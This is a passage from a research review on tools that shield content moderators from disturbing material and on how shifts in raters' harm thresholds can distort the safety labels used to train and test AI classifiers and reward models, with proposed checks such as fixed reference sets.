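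The exclusions may have removed the people whose judgments were most affected by the blur. The three groups ended up nearly equal in size, which weakly suggests that blur did not cause many more exclusions than the other formats.

In the second experiment, 365 people chose their own format, and 70% chose unmodified images. About half of these said they wanted to judge accurately. Anxiety rose just as much among the people who chose greyscale or blur as among the rest, and they had as many intrusions but found them somewhat more distressing. This may be because people who are easily upset were more likely to choose a modified format. Yet 68% of those who chose greyscale said it had made the images less impactful, so an employer who surveyed its moderators about the tool would probably conclude that it worked.

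None of these trials asked people how severe the images were. Lewitzka and colleagues review the closest evidence, an experiment with pictures of surgery. Viewers found the pictures less repulsive with most artistic filters, but they saw both the filtered and unfiltered versions and may have guessed which answer the researchers wanted.

For video, *Exploring intervention techniques to alleviate negative emotions* reports that turning footage into a cartoon, or showing positive videos in between, significantly reduced moderators' negative emotions. The result for positive videos conflicts with Cook and colleagues' finding that pleasant pictures during breaks did not help. According to Park and colleagues, people in the video study were about as accurate with blurred or grey footage as with the original.

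### HateBuffer

Blurring doesn't work for text, because the harm is in the meaning. Park and colleagues therefore built HateBuffer, which covers the target of a hateful comment with a grey box and replaces offensive expressions with milder ones. For example, in a comment that blamed women for Korea's "downfall", it replaced "downfall" with "embarrassing moment". Users can click to see the original.

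The team split 80 people, 11 of whom had some experience as moderators, into four groups of 20 and asked them to act as moderators for a fictional news site. Each person rated the severity of 100 Korean comments, half of them hateful, and chose whether to delete or keep each one. The table gives each group's average results. The share of harmless comments deleted is not in the paper, but it can be calculated to within about 1.5 percentage points from the published accuracy and the share of hateful comments deleted.

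| What the group saw | Severity of hateful comments (1–5) | Hateful comments deleted | Harmless comments deleted | Accuracy | Minutes for 100 comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 3.94 | 62% | 4% | 79% | 18 |
| Target hidden | 3.56 | 54% | 4% | 75% | 18 |
| Wording softened | 3.66 | 67% | 7% | 80% | 26 |
| Both, with originals on request | 3.58 | 71% | 13% | 79% | 25 |

All three versions of the tool lowered the severity ratings by about 0.3 to 0.4 points. The difference remained after the team rescaled each person's ratings to allow for people who rate everything high or low. That rescaling would have removed the difference if every comment had seemed milder by the same amount. So the gap between the ratings of hateful and harmless comments must have shrunk, which made it harder to tell from the ratings which comments were hateful.

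The lower ratings did not come with better moods. Participants' balance of positive and negative feelings, on a scale from −24 to 24, fell from between 10 and 12 to between −0.3 and 2.7, and fatigue rose in every group. The team found no reliable differences between groups on either measure, although with 20 people in each group it could have missed a modest benefit. As with greyscale, many participants still thought the tool helped. Three quarters of those who read softened wording said it had protected their wellbeing.

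Park and colleagues conclude that HateBuffer did not compromise accuracy. Accuracy was 79% both for people who read the original text and for people who had the full tool, but the full-tool group missed fewer hateful comments and wrongly deleted more harmless ones. In signal detection terms, the full-tool group had a criterion of about 0.29 and a d′ of about 1.7, compared with about 0.72 and 2.1 for the original-text group. If these differences are real, the tool made people more inclined to delete comments and somewhat worse at telling hateful comments from harmless ones.

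These differences may not be real. The team found no reliable difference in the share of hateful comments deleted, and the nine-point gap has a margin of error of about 17 points either way. The criterion and d′ are also rough estimates because they come from group averages. The experiment is too small to show whether HateBuffer changed people's decisions.

People found the softened comments milder but still deleted more of them. The Germans and Americans who rated a series of invented posts did the same after their first post. The interviews with people who moderated the softened and original comments suggest a reason. Those who saw the original insults often decided by looking for explicit words, while some of those who read softened wording judged the whole comment and deleted it if it attacked a group without a valid argument. That takes longer, and both groups with softened wording needed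 about 40% more time, which a moderator with an hourly quota might not have.

The interviews also raise the possibility that such a tool protects judgment in the long run. One participant who read the original comments had begun to wonder whether some baseball players had really done something wrong, because so many people were attacking them. People who read comments with the targets hidden or the wording softened said they felt more distant from the opinions expressed. But each of them spent less than an hour on the task, and the team did not measure their opinions.

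### Replacing people with hobbits

In *Reducing the Emotional Distress of Content Moderators through LLM-based Target Substitution*, Jafari and Allan used a language model to replace the group attacked in a post with fictional characters. In the paper's harmless example, an insult to bakers became an insult to hobbits. Twenty-five students, who were women, Muslims or LGBTQ people, each judged 40 posts, half about their own group and half with substituted targets.

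| Measure | Original posts | Substituted posts |
|---|---|---|
| Distress, posts about own group (0–1) | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| Distress, posts about other groups (0–1) | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| Rated intensity, all posts (0–1) | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| Accuracy, all posts | 83% | 72% |

Unlike HateBuffer, the substitution reduced reported distress. This may be partly because the two teams asked about it differently. Jafari and Allan had participants rate how distressing each post was just after rating its intensity, so the two answers may have influenced each other. Park and colleagues measured general mood before and after the whole task. Jafari and Allan also compared distress before the task with distress after each session. The median rise was two points on a ten-point scale after original posts and one point after substituted ones, but only 12 people had complete answers.

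The loss of accuracy is larger than it looks. Because 80% of the posts were hateful, a participant could have scored 80% by calling every post hateful, and the students scored lower than that when the targets were substituted. Most of their extra mistakes were probably hateful posts they judged harmless, since few of the posts were harmless, but the paper reports only overall accuracy.

After substitution, people's accuracy in judging posts about other groups fell 13 points, from 82% to 69%. Because this drop was not statistically significant (p = 0.12), Jafari and Allan suggest that accuracy was similar. But the drop was larger than the significant one for posts about people's own group, and with so few participants, a non-significant result doesn't mean that nothing changed.

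The students may have judged the altered text correctly even when they were wrong about the original post. Most hate speech policies cover attacks on people because of characteristics such as religion or sex, and hobbits are not a protected group, so an insult to hobbits may be harmless as written. The same team gave the posts to five language models, and the models' accuracy fell by about 22% after substitution. This suggests that the altered text contained less evidence of hate, regardless of how readers felt about it.

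### Attending to the surface, or imagining a barrier

Some protective advice changes how raters look at an item rather than the item itself. Guides for journalists, for instance, suggest focusing on details such as clothing rather than faces. If the harm came from thinking about what an image means, focusing on surface details should help, but raters who did this would moderate poorly.

Lewitzka and colleagues tested this in three experiments, reported in *The role of decision making in the negative impact of content moderation*. In the first two, some participants made decisions about the content of disturbing images, while others made decisions about the images' composition. In the third, the comparison group only looked at the images.

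| Experiment | People | Comparison with deciding about content | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 222 | Deciding about composition | People who judged content had fewer intrusions, which were less unwanted and less intense |
| 2 | 225 | Deciding about composition | No difference |
| 3 | 221 | Only looking | People who judged content had a smaller rise in negative emotion, with no other difference |

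Judging what the images meant did no extra harm in any of the experiments, and in two of them it was associated with slightly better outcomes. The benefit in the first did not recur in the second, so it would be unwise to tell moderators that careful judgment protects them. But these results give employers no reason to discourage moderators from considering an item's meaning, which most content rules require.

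The other technique, suggested in a guide from the Dart Center for Journalism and Trauma, is to imagine a sheet of bulletproof glass between oneself and the screen. In *No evidence of protection*, McDonough, Lewitzka and colleagues (2026) gave this instruction to 100 of 202 Mechanical Turk workers and reminded them of it three times as they judged 32 images. This group averaged 9.4 intrusions in five minutes, compared with 9.9 in the control group, and anxiety and mood worsened by about the same amount in both groups. Those told to imagine the glass found their intrusions less vivid, less unwanted and less intrusive, but not reliably less distressing. They also felt no further from the images than the control group.

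Forty of the 100 thought the glass had helped. Their anxiety rose by 6.2 points, compared with 3.7 for the other 60. McDonough and colleagues suggest that the most upset people had the strongest motive to believe in the technique. The team planned this comparison only afterwards, so it needs repeating.

Imaginary glass doesn't hide any of the material, so a moderator who uses it still has all the evidence needed for a correct label. It could lower severity ratings if it made the material feel remote, but the trial did not test this. It measured intrusions, anxiety and mood.

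### A safer view or a faithful label

How much a shielding tool distorts labels depends on what the label is for. To decide whether a picture contains nudity, a moderator may need to uncover only a small part of it, and in the blurring experiment people who could do so lost little or no accuracy. Severity ratings are more easily distorted because a softened comment is milder than the original. If a developer stores the rating with the original comment, it will be attached to a text the rater didn't judge.

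As with the repeated headlines, a small drop in ratings can move many items below a cut-off. If the ratings of a set of hateful comments were spread evenly from 3 to 5 and a developer counted ratings of 4 or higher as severe, half of the comments would qualify. If every rating then fell by 0.36, the average drop in the group that used the full version of HateBuffer, only about a third would qualify.

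Letting raters open the original does not fully solve this problem. Raters with the full tool could see the original wording whenever they liked, but they still rated the comments about as low as people who could not. Some may not have opened the original, and others may have kept their first impression after reading it. A stricter process would use the softened version to warn raters and sort the obvious cases, then show the original before asking for a severity rating. That would give up some of the protection, which would not be worthwhile for material such as child abuse videos, which a platform removes regardless of severity.

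The developer should record which version of a comment each rater saw along with the label. Otherwise, two raters who disagree may seem to have different standards when they read different words.

A tool that slightly distorts labels now could still improve later ones if it keeps raters from becoming desensitized. But it could also make later labels worse. If people judge severity against the range they are used to, someone who has read softened comments for months might rate an ordinary insult as extreme when they see the original wording. The longest of these trials lasted four weeks, and none gave raters the same unmodified items before and after a long period with the tool. Without such a test, employers can't know whether shielding moderators slows a shift in their judgments or causes one.

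## What does a shifted threshold do to safety data, and how can it be detected?

If raters' threshold for calling something harmful rises, they label more harmful outputs as acceptable in safety data, and the errors can affect models trained or tested on that data. Adding raters won't correct this if they have all shifted in the same direction. The most useful check is to have raters relabel a fixed set of items from time to time without knowing that the items are repeats. Experiments show that trained models vary with who labeled the data and how, but nobody seems to have traced a change in a model to a shift caused by exposure. The studies below measured labels and models, not health.

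### From labels to a model

Developers use safety labels to train classifiers, which predict whether a rater would flag an output and can block it before a user sees it. They also use raters' choices between two replies to train a reward model, which scores replies by how much raters would like them. They then train the main AI system to produce replies that score highly.

Suppose raters label 10,000 outputs, 2,000 of them harmful. At first they flag 90% of the harmful outputs and 10% of the harmless ones. Later their threshold rises, and they flag 80% and 5%.

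| | At the start | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful outputs missed | 200 | 400 |
| Harmless outputs flagged | 800 | 400 |
| Outputs flagged in total | 2,600 (26%) | 2,000 (20%) |
| Correct labels | 9,000 (90%) | 9,200 (92%) |

A classifier that copied the later labels exactly would let through twice as many harmful outputs and block half as many harmless ones. Users might prefer it because it would block them less often. In a test, the unchanged system would seem to have become safer, because 20% of its outputs would be flagged instead of 26%.

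Real classifiers don't copy labels exactly, and a shifted threshold would do most of its damage on borderline outputs. Suppose a classifier blocks any output it predicts more than half of raters would flag. It would let through an output whose share of flags had fallen from 55% to 45%, but would still block one whose share had fallen from 98% to 95%.

A simple change in threshold affects reward models less because they learn from comparisons, but raters often weigh harm against helpfulness when comparing replies. Suppose a cautious reply scores 5 for helpfulness and 1 for harm, while a detailed one scores 8 and 5. Subtracting harm from helpfulness gives 4 and 3, so the rater picks the cautious reply. If harm comes to seem half as bad, the totals become 4.5 and 5.5, and the rater picks the detailed one.

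Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk work out how such a change could grow during training. If 20% of the labels come from raters in a changed state, and that state makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose a certain kind of reply, an even choice becomes 53 to 47. A reward model that fits this exactly raises the difference between the two replies' scores by

Δr = ln(0.53 / 0.47) ≈ 0.12

Training then multiplies the odds of the favored reply by e^(Δr/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for departing from the system's original behavior. With λ = 0.1, the odds rise by a factor of about 3.3, so a system that would otherwise have given each reply half the time gives the favored one 77% of the time. This calculation assumes ideal training and uses invented numbers. The paper has no data on real raters, and it predicts that strained raters will favor emotionally validating replies, which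 is different from becoming lenient about harm.

Reward models can be sensitive to a few bad labels. In *SAFER* (2025), reversing the labels on a small share of safety comparisons made a reward model markedly less safe. A shifted threshold would probably do less damage per label, because it would mostly affect close calls, whereas the researchers deliberately reversed some of the safest pairs.

### What trained models pick up from raters

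*Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023) tested whether small changes in how people label hate speech carry over into a model. It used the 3,000 tweets and five layouts that Beck and colleagues later analyzed for order effects. The share of hate labels ranged from 26.8%, when the questions about hate speech and offensive language were on one screen, to 33.5%, when annotators judged the whole batch for hate speech first. The share of offensive labels ranged from 51.6% to 59.0%.

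The team trained separate classifiers on each layout's labels for 2,250 of the tweets and tested them on the other 750. Accuracy, averaged over tweets with and without the label, ranged from 68.1% to 70.4% for hate speech and from 77.2% to 80.2% for offensive language. The classifiers also disagreed about individual tweets. Their agreement on hate speech was between 0.75 and 0.84, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

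The majority labels from the different layouts agreed much less than the classifiers' predictions did, at 0.48 to 0.60, so training seems to have smoothed out some of the differences. Different people labeled the tweets in each layout, with only three labels per tweet, so part of the variation comes from individual raters. The classifiers did no better on test labels from their own layout than on labels from the others. The study shows that the way people collect labels affects the model, but not that each classifier learned its own raters' threshold.

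Later work on AI outputs comes closer to showing that. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025), Ali, Zhao and colleagues asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate replies from a chatbot without safety filters. Men rated the replies 18% less toxic than women did. The team then trained seven language models on equal numbers of ratings from each group. Models trained on women's ratings produced replies about 3.5 percentage points less toxic than models trained on men's ratings did. By comparison, training on everyone's ratings reduced toxicity by about 24 points.

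Men and women differed in their standards before the study began, so this is not evidence of drift. But raters who had become more lenient through exposure could presumably affect a model in the same way.

Ali and colleagues also compared ways of handling disagreement. Majority voting reduced toxicity by about 16 points, while averaging the ratings reduced it by 23 and keeping every rating by 24. Averaging did nearly as well as keeping every rating without giving the model more examples to learn from, so majority voting probably discarded useful information.

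### Why a majority vote can't correct a shared shift

Voting works well when raters make different mistakes. The next table shows the results of voting on the same 10,000 outputs, with three raters per output who make mistakes independently. A lenient rater flags 80% of harmful outputs and 5% of harmless ones, a strict rater flags 95% and 20%, and the other raters still flag 90% and 10%.

| Raters who have shifted | Harmful outputs missed | Harmless outputs flagged | Flagged in total |
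|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56 | 224 | 21.7% |
| One lenient | 92 | 152 | 20.6% |
| One lenient, one strict | 66 | 264 | 22.0% |
| All three lenient | 208 | 58 | 18.5% |

When three raters vote, one lenient and one strict rater nearly cancel each other out. When all three become lenient, the vote misses almost four times as many harmful outputs as before, though still fewer than a single rater would. In practice, raters tend to misjudge the same borderline outputs, so voting would help less than these figures suggest.

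Raters at the same outsourcing firm may well shift together, because they share a queue, a schedule and supervisors. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk show how little a large workforce then helps. If n raters work in each group and the correlation between their labels within the group is ρ, the number of independent opinions shrinks by a factor of

D = 1 + (n − 1)ρ

With groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, D is 20.9, so 1,000 raters provide about as much information as 48 independent ones. Correlation between raters' labels doesn't change the average shift, but it makes the shift harder to measure. Nobody has measured this correlation among people who compare AI replies.

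*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that AI researchers have put great effort into combining labels and too little into checking whether the labels measure what they are supposed to. For example, no method of combining labels will reveal a shift in threshold that all the raters share.

### Labeling the same items again

The simplest check is to slip an item back into a rater's queue and see whether the label changes, and in which direction.

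In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, each hidden repeat appeared in the same batch as the original, so the repeats could not directly test the rise in one annotator's "annoying" labels between batches. Repeating some passages from the first batch in the second would have done so.

Raters who see an item again may remember their earlier answer and repeat it, which hides drift. Or the first viewing may make the item seem milder, as it did with the repeated headlines about corporate wrongdoing. New items avoid both problems, but only if specialists have matched them well for severity.

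A fixed reference set goes further. Specialists agree on the labels for a few hundred items before monitoring starts, and raters then label some of them at regular intervals, mixed into their normal work. This separates a change in the raters from a change in the material. In the example, flags would also have fallen from 26% to 20% if the raters had stayed the same and the number of harmful outputs had dropped from 2,000 to 1,250. A reference set with the original mix shows which happened:

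| What changed | New outputs flagged | Reference items flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 26% | 26% |
| Raters' threshold rose | 20% | 20% |
| Fewer outputs were harmful | 20% | 26% |

Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, used this method on AI systems that grade other AI systems. When the grader changed to a different version, the reference items revealed the change in all 60 runs, and the method never classified it as a change in the system being graded. Li also tested the common practice of rechecking a rolling average after every new item. This raised a false alarm in 75% of runs in which nothing had changed, because repeated testing makes it more likely that random variation will look like drift at some point. An employer who checks raters every week would have the same problem without a stricter standard of evidence.

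The rest of the queue may affect how a moderator judges an item, whereas it doesn't affect an AI grader that scores each item separately. The reference items can therefore show that a moderator's threshold has moved, but not whether years of exposure or that week's queue moved it.

The reference set also needs to be large and to include borderline items. An employer would need roughly 200 harmful reference items in each round to have an 80% chance of detecting that one rater has gone from flagging 90% of such items to flagging 80%. Detecting the same drop across a team of 20 would take about ten items per person in each round, if their answers were independent.

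Test items with obvious answers are not enough to detect a shifted threshold. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* examines data in which 2,571 crowdworkers each labeled 200 pictures of everyday things, with ten attention checks mixed in. It highlights two people who passed the checks even though their accuracy changed gradually during the session. The researchers chose these two because their accuracy had changed, so the examples don't show how common such drift is.

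Preference data has no agreed right answers to put in a reference set. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) points out that annotators can legitimately prefer different replies. Giving raters the same comparisons again can still show that their choices have changed, but not whether the earlier or later choices were better.

### Random assignment, new recruits and a measure of exposure

Randomly mixing the items can keep drift from distorting a comparison, though it doesn't stop the drift itself. Suppose a developer has raters label outputs from the old version of a system in January and from the new one in June. If the raters have become more lenient, the new version will look safer. If they instead label outputs from both versions in June, in random order and without knowing which is which, their leniency affects both. This makes the comparison much fairer, but the raters will still miss too many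 harmful outputs from each version.

Veterans can be compared with new recruits, who have had little exposure at work, but age, training and survivor bias could also explain a difference between the two groups. A better design would have every group of recruits label the reference set at the end of training and again each year. If each new group starts at the same threshold and then moves away from it, something about the job is the likely cause. If later groups start at a different threshold, the training may have changed, perhaps because veterans whose own thresholds have shifted are now teaching the recruits.

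Employers could also estimate the effect of exposure with a statistical model that has a separate term for each rater. Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory*, used one on 50,000 social media comments rated by 10,000 people. For each rating scale, it estimates the odds that a rater chooses level k over the next level down:

ln(p_k / p_(k−1)) = θ − δ − α − τ_k

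Here θ is the hatefulness of the comment, and δ is how hard it is for a comment to score highly on that question. A question about genocide, for example, has a higher δ than one about disrespect. α is the rater's threshold, and τ_k is the size of the step up to level k. The team used the model to show that people were more likely to see elements of hate speech in comments about their own racial group.

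The study did not measure exposure, but researchers could replace α with α + βE, where E is the number of harmful items the rater has seen, in thousands. A positive β would mean that thresholds rise with exposure. If β were 0.1, a rater's odds of choosing the higher level would fall to 37% of their original value after 10,000 such items, so a 50% chance would become 27%.

This method requires a record of what each rater has seen, and several raters must judge the same items. It also can't separate the effects of exposure from those of practice if the two grow together. It would help to randomly assign raters to queues with more or less harmful material, then have them label the reference items again after some time on the same queue.

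### Do written policies and audits hold the line?

School testing suggests that a written standard is not enough. In the United States, NCES, a federal statistics agency, oversees the scoring of pupils' written answers in a national assessment. In 2022, 231 scorers marked about 1.5 million reading answers. Scorers follow scoring guides and must pass a qualifying test before marking the more complex questions, and supervisors reread about 5% of their work. Scorers also rescore answers from an earlier assessment. NCES's *Score Range and Percentage of Exact Agreement for the Constructed-Response Items* records that in 2020 they rescored reading answers from 2012.

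NCES says that for simpler questions, agreement with the old scores should be within 8% of the agreement between scorers in the earlier assessment. An employer who copied only this rule could miss a serious shift. In the example with 10,000 outputs, the higher threshold removes 600 flags, which changes 6% of all labels. That could fall within the tolerance even though every change is in the same direction.

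Scorers sometimes drift. Measurement Incorporated's *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* reports that mathematics scoring stayed fairly stable. Scoring of short answers in English became slightly stricter, while essay scoring became slightly stricter on some traits and moderately more lenient on others. This fits the idea that rules keep clear decisions more stable than decisions that need interpretation.

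Close supervision may help. Abercrombie and colleagues cite a study of abusive language in which more closely supervised experts matched their own earlier labels far more consistently than the crowdworkers did (a kappa of 0.89 against 0.49). But the two groups also differed in expertise and task, and the result doesn't show what happens after years of exposure.

Audits that measure agreement within a team can be misleading. In the example, two raters with independent errors agree on 82% of outputs at the start. After both become more lenient, they agree on 86%, because they agree more often about the harmless outputs, which make up most of the queue. An employer would see agreement improve even though the number of missed harmful outputs had doubled.

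Psychologists have known about this problem since at least 1977, when Alan Kazdin listed observer drift among the things that can distort measures of agreement. It is still easy to overlook. *Empathy Applicability Modeling for General Health Queries* (2026) looked for drift over 1,296 items by tracking the difference between two annotators, and found only occasional local changes. This method would miss drift if both annotators had shifted together, because the difference between them would have stayed the same.

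Someone outside the team can detect drift that its members miss. In *Good role models?*, a study of how parents brush their teeth, all the observers had passed a demanding calibration test, but one observer's coding still drifted. This was discovered only when a second trained observer, who hadn't seen the first one's results, recoded ten of the videos. Drift isn't inevitable, though, and a volleyball study, *Assessing the inter- & intra-reliability of a customised volleyball performance analysis system*, found none over nine months.

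Moderation audits can therefore keep moderators' judgments from drifting only if the standard stays fixed and comes from people whose own judgments have not shifted in the same way. If the policy changes, specialists must relabel the reference items, or moderators who correctly follow the new rule will seem to have drifted.

### When an AI system does the rating

An AI rater doesn't get tired or upset, and a fixed version that judges each item separately has the same threshold all day. But if it was trained on human labels, that threshold came from people. Labels from raters' first weeks could preserve a standard that the raters later lose, while labels made after a shift would keep the shifted standard in use even if all those raters had left.

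The mistake could also spread to other systems. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk give the example of Tülu 3, a family of openly available models whose developers used ratings by OpenAI's GPT-4o as preference data. They propose testing whether a leaning in GPT-4o's replies passed to the Tülu 3 models, even though those models had no contact with the original human raters. Using many copies of one AI rater wouldn't help, because they would all share the same threshold.

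AI raters can change suddenly too. In one of Li's tests, switching between two versions of Google's Gemini made the grader slightly more lenient. A provider may update its model without users knowing, and the update affects every later label. A human-labeled reference set can detect the change, but it can't show whether the people who labeled it had the right threshold.

People who check an AI system's labels may not judge them independently either. Kern and colleagues expect that researchers will increasingly ask annotators to review labels suggested by AI, and warn that annotators may rely too much on the suggestions. Moderators who must match automated decisions to meet a target have an even stronger reason to agree with them. High agreement between people and software could then mean that both are following a threshold set by an earlier group of raters.

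Testing the AI rater on held-out labels doesn't reveal a shifted threshold if the raters who labeled the training data also produced those labels. Some of the test labels should come from people with little exposure to disturbing content who apply the written policy without seeing the AI system's answer.
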